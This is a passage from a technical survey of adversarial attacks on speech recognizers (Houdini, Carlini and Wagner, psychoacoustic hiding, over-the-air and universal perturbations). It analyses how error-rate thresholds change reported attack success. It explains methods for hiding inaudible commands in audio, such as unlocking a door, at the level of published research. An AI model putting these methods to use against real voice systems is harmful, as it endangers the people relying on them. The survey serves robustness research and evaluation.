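$$\frac{\partial \ell_H}{\partial g(x,y)} = -\frac{e^{-m^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\text{WER}(y,\hat{y}), \qquad \frac{\partial \ell_H}{\partial g(x,\hat{y})} = +\frac{e^{-m^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\text{WER}(y,\hat{y})$$

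The WER between two given texts is a fixed number here, so the attack doesn't need to differentiate an edit distance. Backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients in a neural network, carries these two values back to the input. Each step of the attack lowers the score of the true text and raises the score of $\hat{y}$.

A probability can't exceed 1, so the Houdini loss never exceeds the WER of $\hat{y}$. This gives an attacker the lower bound they want, and the loss approaches the WER as $\hat{y}$'s lead in score grows. If $\hat{y}$ really is the highest-scoring text, then $m$ is at most zero and the probability is at least 0.5, so the loss lies between half the WER and all of it. In the example, with the logarithm of the probability as the score, $m$ is $-0.92$ for both noises and the probability is 0.82. The Houdini loss is therefore 0.16 for noise A and 0.49 for noise B.

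If the recognizer transcribes the clean clip correctly at the start of an attack, $\hat{y}$ equals $y$, so the WER and the gradient are both zero. The attacker then has to replace $\hat{y}$ with some other text. Cisse and colleagues say that any alternative will do, such as the text with the second-highest score.

### The speech experiments

The recognizer followed the design of DeepSpeech 2, with two convolutional layers, seven recurrent layers and CTC training, but no separate language model. Its WER on clean speech was 12% and its CER was 1.5%. Cisse and colleagues attacked all 2,620 clips in the clean test set of LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, once with each loss. The limit $\varepsilon$ is the largest change allowed to any single input value. They used "Forty Two", a joke from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, as $\hat{y}$ for every clip.

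| $\varepsilon$ | WER, CTC loss | WER, Houdini | CER, CTC loss | CER, Houdini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20% | 46.5% | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| 0.1 | 29.8% | 66.5% | 4% | 6.5% |
| 0.2 | 51% | 85.4% | 6.9% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 68% | 96.1% | 9.3% | 12% |

Houdini raised the WER more than the CTC attack did at every perturbation size. At the smallest size, the WER under Houdini was 2.3 times the WER under the CTC attack. That ratio understates the gap, because the recognizer had a WER of 12% before any attack. Houdini added 34.5 points to that, and the CTC attack added 8.

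The CERs look strangely low. English words average between five and six characters with the space, so a CER of 12% is about two wrong characters for every three words, yet the WER is 96%. That could only happen if many of the errors fell on spaces, where one wrong character can make two words wrong. The clean figures have the same odd ratio, so the cause may be how the team calculated the CER. The comparison between the two losses should still hold, but a success criterion based on these CERs would give very different results from one based on WER. With an average of 12% over clips, at most 24% of the clips could have a CER above 50%. Cisse and colleagues set no threshold. Their abstract mentions a higher "success rate", but for speech they report only average error rates.

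In the listening test, about 100 people heard two clips and then a third, and had to decide which of the first two it matched. At least nine people judged each of 100 altered clips. They were right 53.73% of the time, and Cisse and colleagues conclude that people can't tell the clips apart. If 900 answers were independent, guessing would give a score that far from 50% only about 2.5% of the time, so listeners may well have heard a slight difference. The clips in this test had an $\varepsilon$ of 0.05, so the result applies to the attack with a WER of 46.5%, not to the 96.1% at the loudest setting. In a published review for NIPS (2017), the conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer also reported a buzz in the audio samples and suspected that it came from the step that turns spectrograms back into sound.

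The team also tried the probit loss, an older alternative that adds random noise to the network's parameters and averages the resulting error. At the same $\varepsilon$, it caused a CER of 5.97%, compared with Houdini's 4.5%, but it took 20 times the computation and listeners could pick out every altered clip.

Cisse and colleagues tested the attack on a commercial recognizer, Google Voice, by playing clips aloud to an Android phone. They had made the noise without access to the recognizer. In one of the two examples they print, "Her bearing was graceful and animated" became "Mary was grateful then admitted", and the WER for the whole sentence rose from 20% to 80%. In the other, it rose from 12% to 65%. Two examples can't establish how often the attack works, but they fit the later finding that an attack transfers much more easily when any wrong text counts as success.

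Targeted attacks worked less well. When the target sounded like the original, the output moved toward the target but didn't match it exactly. For the target "a green thank saint frenzier", the recognizer gave "a green thanked saint fredstus savia", a WER of 60% against the target. When the target sounded different, the output was wrong but often not close to the target. A CTC-based attack overcame this limit the following year. On two image tasks, locating body joints and labeling every pixel, attacks using Houdini also beat those using the training loss, though one NIPS reviewer saw no huge difference there.

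### How much the WER contributed

In the main experiment, $\hat{y}$ was always "Forty Two". The WER of "Forty Two" is 100% against any true text of two or more words that contains neither "forty" nor "two". The factor meant to bring the WER into the attack was therefore 1 for nearly every clip.

It would have made little difference even if it had varied. For a limit on the largest change, the attack step that Cisse and colleagues give uses only the sign of the gradient at each input value. Any positive factor common to the whole gradient drops out, and the WER is such a factor as long as $\hat{y}$ stays fixed. (So is $e^{-m^2/2}$, which they expect to be close to 1 because they expect a small margin. That suits the second-best text better than "Forty Two". At a margin of 10 the factor is about $2 \times 10^{-22}$.)

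The remaining difference is the margin. The CTC attack only makes the true text less likely, while Houdini also makes "Forty Two" more likely, which probably explains the gain. To output two short words for a long clip, the recognizer must predict a blank in almost every frame, so pushing it toward "Forty Two" disturbs the whole sentence, whereas the CTC loss can keep growing from damage in one place. The experiment is good evidence that the training loss is a poor objective for an attacker, but not that including the WER helps. The lower bound doesn't apply to this experiment, because the recognizer hardly ever output "Forty Two".

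More recent results also suggest that maximizing the training loss is not the best way to raise the WER. Arcos-Holzinger, Erfani and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models*, compared two attacks with equally loud noise on 918 LibriSpeech clips. One maximized the CTC training loss, while the other did not use the text and pushed the network's last hidden layer as far as possible from its values for the clean clip. At an SNR of 20 decibels, the CTC attack raised the average WER by 20 points on the WavLM recognizer and by 5 points on wav2vec 2.0, while the hidden-layer attack raised it by 47 and 51 points.

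They also counted a clip as a success if its WER was at least 30% and at least 20 percentage points above its WER without noise. The second condition keeps the attack from getting credit for mistakes the recognizer makes anyway. The CTC attack met both conditions on 28% of the clips for WavLM at 20 decibels, and the other attack did so on 73%.

Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, describe a related problem with targeted attacks. If the target is "ABCD" and the recognizer already outputs "ABCX", lowering the CTC loss still makes the "A" more like an "A", although only the last letter needs to change. An untargeted attack can similarly waste effort making a wrong word more wrong. Reducing a correct letter's probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 adds 4.6 to the loss but probably no new error, whereas reducing another correct letter's from 0.99 to 0.01 adds the same amount and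 very likely spoils a word.

### Other ways to put the WER into a loss

People who train recognizers have the same problem in reverse, and they have found a loss in which the WER does affect the direction. Prabhavalkar, Sainath and colleagues (2017), in *Minimum Word Error Rate Training for Attention-based Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, minimize the expected number of word errors. If $W(h)$ is the number of errors in text $h$ and $\overline{W}$ the average over all texts, weighted by their probabilities, the gradient is

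$$\sum_h P(h \mid x)\,\big(W(h) - \overline{W}\big)\, \nabla \log P(h \mid x)$$

If the texts with one and three errors each have probability 0.1 for the clean clip in the example, the average is 0.4 errors. The weights in the sum are $-0.32$ for the true text, $0.06$ for the text with one error and $0.26$ for the text with three. An attacker who followed this gradient upward would push the text with three errors more than four times as hard as the text with one.

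The sum runs over every possible text, so it needs an approximation, and the approximation can bring the gap back. When Prabhavalkar and colleagues estimated the sum from random samples, the expected number of errors fell by about half, but the WER of the text that beam search chose got worse. Using only the few most likely texts worked better and cut the WER of one recognizer from 8.1% to 7.5%. They started from a model trained in the ordinary way and kept some of the ordinary loss for stability. Sampling did give a 5% relative improvement on a different kind of recognizer in Shannon (2017), *Optimizing expected word error rate via sampling for speech recognition*. *Fun-ASR Technical Report* (2025) describes a recent use of the idea, reinforcement learning with a reward based on the WER.

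For an attacker, this method is again weakest at the start, when the recognizer is nearly certain of the right text. Almost all the samples are then correct, so they provide almost no differences in error to learn from.

One can also train a second network to predict the edit distance and use that network's gradient, much as one attack on translation systems does with BLEU. But *FEDS* (2021), a study of software that reads text in photographs, found that these predictions are often inaccurate. *FEDS* therefore computes the true edit distance each time and trains only on examples where the prediction is close to the true value.

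Attacks that don't use gradients can optimize the edit distance directly. *Adversarial Black-Box Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition Systems using Multi-Objective Evolutionary Optimization* (Khare, Aralikatte and Mani, 2018) describes an attack that starts with 100 noisy copies of a clip. The attack keeps the copies that sound most like the original and whose transcripts differ most from the original transcript, then combines and alters them for up to 50 rounds. The paper reports a 980% relative increase in DeepSpeech's WER, from 0.5 to 5.4, but these figures appear to be wrong words per clip, not divided by the length of the reference.

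### Why attacks still push up the training loss

Almost a decade after Houdini, attacks still commonly optimize the training loss instead of the word error rate (WER). In *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026), the standard untargeted attack maximizes the CTC loss of the true transcript. In *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (2026), Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan call the training loss a surrogate for transcription error and use the WER only for scoring.

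Convenience is probably much of the reason. The training loss comes with the recognizer, has a gradient even while the transcript is still correct, and requires no choice of $\hat{y}$ and no decoding at each step. It is often strong enough, too. With 100 steps and their loudest noise, Prescott and colleagues raised the WER of a small Whisper model from 5% to 96%, while random noise of the same size left it at 6%. A better loss could add little there. On wav2vec 2.0, which uses CTC, the same procedure reached only 34%. Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues found the CTC loss much weaker than the alternative on this same model, so a study that relies on the CTC loss may make such a recognizer seem more robust than it is.

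A weak substitute matters less when the aim is to show that a system is vulnerable. In *TransferBreaker*, noise that maximizes the training loss of a public model raises the average WER of privately fine-tuned versions from 16.4% to 92.6%, without querying them. The formal criterion is that the WER with noise must be "≫" the WER without it, with no numerical threshold.

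## DeepSpeech and the targeted attack: the transcript must match a chosen sentence

Houdini could push a transcript toward a chosen sentence but could not make the two match. A year later, Carlini and Wagner achieved an exact match by adding faint noise to ordinary recordings, so that DeepSpeech transcribed them as whatever sentence the attacker chose. They counted an attempt as a success only if the output matched that sentence exactly, so their threshold $t$ is zero even when errors are counted in characters. Later researchers mostly kept exact matching as the goal, but some scored their attacks by the average word error rate (WER) against the target, which can give a very different impression of how well an attack works.

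### Why a misspelling doesn't count

Carlini and Wagner set aside untargeted attacks because, they argue, making a recognizer write "test sentense" instead of "test sentence" "does little to help an adversary". One of the two words is wrong, so the WER is 50%, which would count as a success under many of the thresholds in this field. But the character error rate is only 1 in 13, or about 8%, and any reader would understand the output. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Qin, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) gives the same reason for studying only targeted attacks.

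This is a good argument against a rule that accepts any error, but a weaker one against untargeted attacks in general. Houdini reached a WER of 96% at its loudest setting, which is far beyond misspelling, and the dissident in the Kenansville scenario only needs to ruin the transcript. Exact matching suits an attacker who wants a machine to take a specific action, such as opening a door.

Even for that attacker, the rule can be too strict. If the target is "open the door" and the recognizer outputs "open the doors", the attack fails, although a voice assistant might well open the door.

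### The search for the quietest noise

Carlini and Wagner had full access to the model and fed it sound files directly. They measured noise by comparing its loudest sample with the loudest sample of the recording:

$$\text{dB}_x(\delta) = 20\log_{10}\frac{\max_i|\delta_i|}{\max_i|x_i|}$$

The result is negative when the noise is quieter than the speech, and lower values mean quieter noise. Ideally, the attacker would minimize this number subject to $f(x+\delta) = y^*$, where $y^*$ is the chosen sentence. Gradient descent works poorly with that constraint because the transcript changes in jumps, so the attack replaces it with the CTC loss toward the target, $\ell = -\log P(y^* \mid x+\delta)$.

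A perfect substitute would reach zero exactly when the text matches. A CTC loss of zero guarantees a match, since the target then has probability 1, but a match doesn't require a loss of zero. In one plotted example, the transcript was correct only once the loss had fallen below 10. A loss of 10 means the target has a probability of about 0.00005, which can still be enough if every other text is less likely. Lowering the loss beyond that point makes the model more confident in a sentence it already outputs, and may require extra noise.

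Minimizing the peak of the noise directly also tended to make the search oscillate. They therefore solved a slightly different problem,

$$\min_\delta\; \lVert\delta\rVert_2^2 + c\,\ell(x+\delta,\, y^*) \quad\text{such that}\quad \text{dB}_x(\delta) \le \tau,$$

where $\tau$ is a ceiling on the noise. The ceiling starts high. Each time the search finds a solution, the attacker lowers it and continues from there, until no solution turns up. The success rule thus steers the attack as well as scoring it. If a sentence with one wrong word were good enough, the ceiling could drop further and the final noise could be quieter.

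Carlini and Wagner tested the targeted attack on the first 100 test clips of Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of volunteer recordings, with ten randomly chosen incorrect target sentences for each clip. Every attempt succeeded. The average distortion was −31 decibels, which puts the peak of the noise at about 3% of the peak of the speech. They compare this to the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking.

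The 100% success rate is less informative than the distortion measurements, because the attack had no fixed noise limit. For 95% of the attempts, the distortion was between −15 and −45 decibels. At −15 decibels, the peak amplitude of the noise is 18% of that of the speech. With a fixed limit of −31 decibels, about half of the attempts would probably have failed.

Each extra character in the target sentence required about 0.1 decibels more noise. Longer recordings were easier to attack, and Carlini and Wagner found a likely reason when they made DeepSpeech output nothing at all with noise below −45 decibels. Because silencing sounds takes so little noise, an attacker with a long recording can silence the unwanted ones and keep those that happen to fit the target. Starting from classical music, which contains no speech to reuse, took noise at −20 decibels and four times as many steps as starting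 from speech.

A single large gradient step is often enough to fool an image classifier. Against DeepSpeech, it could corrupt the transcript but not turn it into a chosen sentence. The loss fell at first, then levelled off well before the transcript matched the target.

### A second stage, and the decoder it depends on

The CTC loss keeps strengthening letters that are already right. To avoid this waste, Carlini and Wagner added a second stage that works on one frame at a time. Many frame-by-frame sequences collapse to the same text, so the attack first needs to settle on one of them. It takes the sequence $\pi$ that the noise from the first stage already produces and holds it fixed. If $p_i(s)$ is the network's score for symbol $s$ in frame $i$, the new loss for that frame is

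$$\ell_i = \max\Big(\max_{s\neq\pi_i} p_i(s) - p_i(\pi_i),\; 0\Big).$$

The paper prints the two scores in the opposite order, which would reward the wrong symbol, but its explanation makes clear which order is meant. Suppose the target symbol in a frame is "d". If the network gives "d" 0.3 and "x" 0.5, the loss is 0.2 and the attack keeps changing the audio. Once "d" has the highest score, the loss is zero and that frame needs no more noise. Each frame also gets its own weight $c_i$, because some characters are harder to produce than others and a single weight would have to be large enough for the hardest.

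The second stage reduced the average distortion from −31 to −38 decibels, which cuts the peak of the noise by more than half. But these quieter clips are only guaranteed to work if the recognizer uses greedy decoding, which takes the most likely symbol in each frame. With beam search, the transcripts were often closer to the target than to the original sentence but did not match the target, so they count as failures under the exact-match rule. Part of the 7-decibel reduction therefore comes from attacking an easier decoder.

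The same loss helps to find how much text fits into a recording. DeepSpeech outputs one symbol per frame at 50 frames per second, so it can write at most 50 characters per second. Carlini and Wagner reached that limit with noise at −18 decibels. Conversational English is about 150 words a minute, or roughly 15 characters a second, so the attack can make DeepSpeech write about three times as much text as a person would say in the same time.

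### What an average error rate leaves out

Suppose an attacker wants the ten words "please unlock the front door and turn off the alarm" and tries two methods on 100 recordings each:

| | Perfect transcripts | Other transcripts | Average WER against the target | Success rate at $t=0$ | Success rate at $t=10\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 90 | 10 with every word wrong | 10% | 90% | 90% |
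| Method B | none | 100 with one word wrong | 10% | 0% | 100% |

The two methods have the same average WER, and which one looks better depends on the threshold. Whether method B is useful to an attacker depends on which word it gets wrong. A command to unlock a door can still work if the transcript is missing "please", but not if it is missing "unlock".

More generally, let $w$ be the average WER, $N$ the number of words in each target and $s$ the share of exact matches. A failed clip has at least one word error, so its WER is at least $1/N$ and $s \ge 1 - Nw$. If no clip has a WER above 100%, each failed clip adds at most 1 to the sum of the WERs, so $s \le 1 - w$. For ten-word targets and an average WER of 10%, the success rate can be anything from 0 to 90%. For five-word targets and the same WER, it is at least 50%. The average WER therefore gives a narrower range for the success rate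 when the targets are short.

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018), Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues attacked Kaldi, an open-source recognizer in which a network estimates the speech sounds and a separate search turns them into words. They mostly report the average WER against the target. With no limit on how audible the noise could be, the average WER on speech clips was 2.1% after 500 steps. With the strictest limit, it was 138.2%.

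An attack that has no effect can produce a word error rate (WER) above 100%. In one of their examples, the speaker says a 21-word sentence about the cost of a Disney project, and the target is the 8-word sentence "I am a space invader coming for you". If the noise has no effect, the recognizer writes the original sentence, which takes 21 edits to turn into the target, so the WER is 21/8, or 262.5%. The score of a failed attack can thus depend mainly on how much longer the speech is than the target. If every failure in a test scored 262.5% and every other clip matched its target perfectly, an average of 138% would mean that 47% of the attacks had succeeded.

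Schönherr and colleagues also ran a test in which only a WER of 0% counted as success. They made 100 random pairs of recording and target for speech and another 100 for music, checked the transcript every 100 steps, and stopped at the first match or after 5,000 steps. At most 9 of 100 attacks failed in any setting, including the strictest noise limit, where the average WER in the other test was 138%. The figures aren't directly comparable because the two tests used different sentences and numbers of steps. Still, the attack nearly always worked at this limit with enough steps, whereas a reader who saw only the average WER would think it had failed.

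Qin and colleagues report both the WER and the share of exact matches. They attacked Lingvo, an encoder-decoder recognizer from Google, with 1,000 audiobook clips and targets of about the same length as the original sentences. When they fed the files in directly, all 1,000 outputs matched their targets, so the two measures agreed. The measures no longer agreed when a simulator added room echoes.

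Two other studies give both figures. *SMACK* (Yu, Chang and colleagues) changes the rhythm and pitch of the speech instead of adding noise, and its attack has access only to the transcripts. *IMPERIO* (Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues, 2020) tests its clips through a loudspeaker in real rooms and states that a real attack succeeds only at a WER of 0%.

| Recordings | Average WER | Exact matches |
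|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, random phrases, DeepSpeech 2 | 9.8% | 88.3% |
| Yu and colleagues, "transfer evil a thousand dollars" | 9.3% | 73.3% |
| Qin and colleagues, attacked speech in simulated rooms | 14.45% | 62.96% |
| Qin and colleagues, clean speech in simulated rooms | 15.42% | 31.37% |
| *IMPERIO*, trained with long echoes | 33.3% | 2 of 20 |
| *IMPERIO*, trained with short echoes | 42.2% | 5 of 20 |

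(For clean speech the reference is the true text, and for all the others it is the target.)

In the simulated rooms, attacked and clean speech had almost the same WER, but the attacked clips matched their reference twice as often. This is because ordinary recognition errors were spread across many clips, while the attack tended either to produce the exact sentence or to get many words wrong. Assuming the clips are of similar length, clean clips with any error had about 22% of their words wrong on average, and failed attacks had about 39%. Yu and colleagues' results show the same effect between two sets of attacks, with WERs half a percentage point apart but success rates 15 points apart.

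In the *IMPERIO* rows, the attack with the lower WER has fewer exact matches. With only 20 clips, a difference of three could easily be chance. But the two measures can mathematically rank attacks in opposite orders, so WER can't replace the success rate even for ranking attacks.

Papers on attacks against newer recognizers still report both success rate and WER, sometimes for different goals. *GhostPrefix* (2026) describes an attack that plays a sound before the speech begins. On six versions of Whisper, it reports success rates of 84 to 99.6% for the targeted attack and an average WER of about 100% for the untargeted one.

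### Hiding the noise instead of shrinking it

A limit on the peak or energy of the noise only roughly reflects what people hear. A loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible, an effect called masking. MP3 compression saves space by discarding the masked parts of a recording, and an attacker can hide noise in those parts.

Schönherr and colleagues took their hearing thresholds from MP3 compression. For each moment and frequency, the thresholds give the level below which people shouldn't hear a change. A setting $\lambda$ lets the noise exceed them by a set number of decibels. On one test set, the WER against the target was 1.4% without any thresholds. With $\lambda$ at 20 decibels it rose to 64.3%, while the average excess over the thresholds fell from 11.6 to 7.0 decibels. They then chose when each sound of the target should occur to best fit the recording, which lowered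 the WER to 36.4% and the excess to 5.5 decibels.

Qin and colleagues put masking into the loss. They cut the recording into overlapping windows and compute a threshold $\theta_x(k)$ for each frequency band $k$. If $\bar p_\delta(k)$ is the level of the noise in that band, the penalty for one window is the average excess:

$$\ell_\theta = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} \max\{\bar p_\delta(k) - \theta_x(k),\; 0\}$$

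where $K$ is the number of bands. The attack minimizes the recognizer's loss toward the target plus $\alpha\,\ell_\theta$. Starting this way from scratch worked poorly, so they first find small noise that fools the recognizer under an ordinary peak limit. They then drop the limit and let the masking penalty reshape the noise, which may end up with more energy than before. Every 20 steps the program checks for an exact match and, if it finds one, raises $\alpha$ to make the noise less audible. Every 50 steps it lowers $\alpha$ if the match has gone.

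Masking and the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) can differ on which noise is acceptable. The successful clips of Schönherr and colleagues had an average SNR of 21.8 decibels with $\lambda$ at 20 and 19.4 decibels with $\lambda$ at zero, so the clips made under the stricter hearing limit, $\lambda$ at zero, had more noise energy. Neither average would meet the 30-decibel limit in *There is more than one kind of robustness*.

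### What listeners noticed

Carlini and Wagner ran no listening test and invited readers to listen for themselves. Qin and colleagues compared that attack with their own, using 80 people recruited online, and asked three different questions:

| Question | Unaltered clip | Carlini and Wagner's attack | Masked noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this clip have any background noise? (yes) | 19% | 66% | 23% |
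| Which of two clips is more natural? (chose the original over the altered clip) | – | 82% | 66% |
| Are these two clips identical? (yes, compared with the original) | 85% | 24% | 76% |

Whether people can hear the attack depends on the test. People who heard one clip in isolation reported noise in the masked version about as often as in the original, and the difference was not statistically significant. Given both clips, they picked the original 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The word "imperceptible" in the paper's title is therefore accurate only for the single-clip test, which Qin and colleagues consider the most realistic. That seems right, since a victim rarely has the original for comparison.

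Schönherr and colleagues asked 22 listeners in a soundproof room to type what they heard. The listeners' WER was 12.59% for original clips and 12.61% for attacked ones, and nobody made out the hidden sentence. This shows that the original speech remained intelligible, but not that the noise was inaudible. In a second test, 30 people rated sound quality from 0 to 100, and the analysis included 27 of them. Listeners rated attacked clips made with hearing thresholds above those made without them, but usually rated the original highest.

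### Through a loudspeaker

Carlini and Wagner's clips stopped working when played aloud. Adding even a little random noise to the file kept DeepSpeech from transcribing the target sentence. They could make a clip withstand such noise, but this increased the distortion by about 10 decibels. Making a clip withstand MP3 compression increased it by about 15.

A room does more damage, because the microphone picks up echoes along with the direct sound. The usual model is a convolution. The recorded sound is the original plus many delayed, weaker copies of itself, and a list of numbers called the room impulse response gives the delays and strengths. Qin and colleagues generated 1,000 random rooms and searched for noise that worked across them on average:

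$$\min_\delta\; \mathbb{E}_{h}\big[\,\ell(h * (x+\delta),\, y^*)\,\big]$$

where $h$ is the impulse response of a random room and $*$ stands for convolution. In 100 new simulated rooms, neither Carlini and Wagner's attack nor the masked noise ever produced the target. The noise trained on many rooms did so 63% of the time, but every listener could hear it. Adding the masking penalty reduced the rate to about 50% and raised the WER from 14% to 23%, and 83% of listeners still heard noise. That 50% may also be generous. The masking step worked for only 81% of the clips, and if the figure leaves out the rest, the rate over all of them is about 40%.

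None of these clips worked in a real room, but those in *IMPERIO* occasionally did. Schönherr and colleagues used a similar method against Kaldi and played the clips in a laboratory with adjustable acoustics. As the time echoes took to die away increased from 0.42 to 0.65 seconds, the WER of the version trained with short echoes rose from 42% to 92%, and its exact matches fell from 5 of 20 to none. Training with longer echoes kept the WER to 69% in the most echoing setting, with 2 exact matches, but required louder noise. When they applied hearing thresholds in the least echoing setting, the WER was 63% to 70%, and two of the three versions had no exact matches.

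In another test, the loudspeaker stood outside an office with the door open. The average WER was 82.7%, yet one clip in 20 matched the target sentence perfectly. Schönherr and colleagues argue that one is enough, because an attacker can make a whole batch and use the most robust clip. This is a fair point about the danger, but it means judging the attack by its best clip instead of its average one. The attacker also needs access to a similar recognizer and room to find out which clip is best.

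Success rates also depend on how a paper counts repeated playbacks. *IMPERIO* played each clip five times and apparently counted it as a success if any playback gave a perfect transcript. A clip that works one time in five would pass that test 67% of the time ($1-0.8^5$). *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026) also requires a perfect match but averages over ten playbacks, so the same clip would score about 20%. The reported success rates could therefore differ by a factor of three, even though both rules use $t=0$.

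Attacks that change the speech itself may work better when played aloud in a room than attacks that add noise. In tests by Yu and colleagues, altered speech played through a loudspeaker succeeded 57% of the time at half a meter and 30% at two meters, compared with 24% and 5% for an earlier attack that adds noise. Their clips averaged 85% when fed directly into five recognizers. The loudspeaker figures seem to include attacks on systems that identify speakers, so they are only a rough guide to how often an attack produces the exact transcript.

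### Noise for words not yet spoken

Apart from *GhostPrefix*, which plays its sound before the speech, these attacks need the whole recording in advance. An attacker who wants to add noise to live speech has to produce it before hearing the words it will cover. *Hearing the Unspoken* describes an attack that does this by using a language model to guess what the speaker will say next. The attack aims only to make the transcript wrong, so its success again depends on how wrong the transcript is, not on an exact match.

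The attack transcribes between one and four seconds of speech with the same recognizer it is meant to fool. Llama 3 8B, a small language model from Meta, then predicts up to 15 tokens of what comes next. A separate network turns the audio so far, its transcript and the predicted text into three seconds of noise at an SNR of 20 decibels. The researchers trained this network to maximize the CTC loss of wav2vec 2.0 on the true text.

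In its best setting, the attack raised the pooled WER on LibriSpeech from 2% to 35.6%, compared with 12.2% for a reimplementation of an earlier live attack that uses only sound. The average WER per clip was higher, at 49.6%, because three seconds of noise cover a larger share of a short clip than of a long one. The median WER was 93% for clips of 6 to 15 words and 27% for longer ones.

To define success, *Hearing the Unspoken* uses the increase in WER over the same clip without noise:

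$$S(\tau) = \text{share of clips with}\;\; \text{WER}(r, f(x+\delta)) - \text{WER}(r, f(x)) \ge \tau$$

Here $\tau$ is a threshold on the increase in WER, whereas in Carlini and Wagner's attack it is a ceiling on the noise. The paper plots $S(\tau)$ over many thresholds. In the best setting, WER rose by at least 10 percentage points on 76.5% of the LibriSpeech clips but by at least 100 points on only 14.6%, so the attack can look strong or weak depending on the threshold. On Common Voice, where the clips are shorter and the clean WER was already 26%, the same attack reached 98.3% and 85.5% at these two thresholds.

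Researchers could use the same kind of curve for targeted attacks, showing the share of clips whose WER relative to the target is at or below each value. The share at zero would be the exact-match rate, and the rest of the curve would show whether the failures were near misses.

The 35.6% applies to noise that starts the instant the attacker stops listening. In practice, the whole process took 0.66 seconds on average, nearly all of it spent on the language model. A one-second delay leaves enough time for this, and with that delay the WER averaged 17% over the four listening times. The same network without any text reached 14%, and a fixed noise that ignores the speech reached 12%. The forecast still helps, but much less than the 35.6% suggests.

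It is also unclear how much the guessed words matter. Replacing the forecast with the recognizer's own transcript of the coming words weakened the attack in every test without a delay, from 35.6% to 23.5% in the best setting. The researchers conclude that having text helps the network even when the text is wrong. An attack given the entire recording in advance also did worse, at 17%. Extra information shouldn't hurt, so this result probably reflects weaknesses in that attack more than the value of forecasts.

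The noise partly transferred to HuBERT, another self-supervised recognizer with CTC, where the WER reached 19%. On a small version of Whisper, the WER stayed within about 1.5 points of the 4% measured on clean audio, and it rose by 10 points or more on fewer than 9% of the clips.

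## A universal noise and the 50% character error threshold

Most attacks on speech recognizers compute new noise for every recording. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems*, Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2019) looked instead for a single clip of noise that would spoil DeepSpeech's transcript of almost any recording. An attacker could prepare the clip once and add it to speech they have never heard. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the character error rate (CER) between a recording's transcripts with and without the noise was above 50%. One of their clips succeeded on 89% of the test recordings. This threshold is much stricter than counting any error, but studies of how people judge transcripts suggest that it is only a rough guide to whether the meaning was preserved.

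### Why half the characters

Neekhara and colleagues wanted transcripts so garbled that a reader could not work out the original. They cite Carlini and Wagner's "test sentense" example, but instead of setting untargeted attacks aside, they made the untargeted goal harder to reach. If $C(x)$ is the transcript of a recording $x$ and $v$ is the noise, the attack succeeds on $x$ when

$$\text{CER}\big(C(x),\, C(x+v)\big) > t, \qquad t = 0.5.$$

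The reference is DeepSpeech's own transcript of the clean recording.

They did not test whether people can still understand a transcript at this level of error, so the exact number is a judgment call, but it is a demanding one. If "turn off the kitchen light" becomes "turn of a chicken light", three of the five words are wrong but only 8 of the 26 characters, a CER of 31%. Olivier and colleagues found that two unrelated English sentences have a CER of about 80–85%, so a transcript at the 50% threshold is roughly 60% of the way to an unrelated sentence.

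### How the threshold steers the search

A universal noise has to work on most recordings, not just one. Neekhara and colleagues therefore looked for a $v$ that meets two conditions:

$$\max_i |v_i| < \varepsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad P_x\big[\text{CER}(C(x),\, C(x+v)) > t\big] \ge \delta$$

Here $\varepsilon$ limits how far the noise can move each audio sample, on a scale from about −32,768 to 32,767. $\delta$ is the target success rate. The noise is 150,000 samples long, or about nine seconds. The program trims it for shorter recordings and pads it with silence for longer ones.

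The algorithm, which they adapted from one for images, starts with silence and goes through a set of training recordings. For each recording it does the following:

1. It adds the current noise and computes the CER against the clean transcript.
2. If the CER is already above 50%, it leaves the noise alone and goes to the next recording.
3. Otherwise it looks for the smallest extra noise $r$ that lifts the CER above 50%.
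4. It adds $r$ to the shared noise and trims any sample that exceeds $\varepsilon$.

After each pass the program measures the success rate on a separate set of recordings, and it stops once the rate reaches $\delta$.

The third step is the hard one, because the CER has no useful gradient. The image version nudges each picture across the boundary between two classes, but a recognizer makes a decision at every frame, so there is no single boundary to cross. Neekhara and colleagues fell back on the usual substitute and minimized

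$$c\,\lVert r\rVert_2^2 - \text{CTC loss}\big(x+v+r,\; C(x)\big),$$

which makes the clean transcript less likely while keeping $r$ small. The CER decides when to stop, but it has no influence on the direction of each step.

Suppose a recording has a CER of 30% with the current noise. Successive steps might raise this to 38%, 47% and 53%, and then the program moves on. If any error counted as success, it would have skipped this recording from the start, and if $t$ were 0.8 it would have kept going. The threshold therefore determines which recordings shape the noise. Since $\varepsilon$ caps the loudness, it makes sense to focus on recordings that are still transcribed mostly correctly. But changes made for one recording can reduce the errors in another, so a single pass may not be enough.

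### Results on DeepSpeech and WaveNet

Neekhara and colleagues trained the noise on 5,000 recordings from Common Voice, then tested it on recordings that were not used in training. They also ran the noisy test recordings through a second recognizer, based on a different kind of network called WaveNet, without adjusting the noise for it.

| Bound $\varepsilon$ | Peak of noise relative to speech | DeepSpeech success | DeepSpeech mean CER | WaveNet success | WaveNet mean CER |
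|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −42 dB | 56.1% | 64% | – | – |
| 150 | −38 dB | 72.5% | 82% | 27.0% | 37% |
| 200 | −36 dB | 80.5% | 95% | 31.2% | 40% |
| 300 | −32 dB | 89.1% | 111% | 42.1% | 47% |
| 400 | −30 dB | 88.2% | 107% | 63.3% | 60% |

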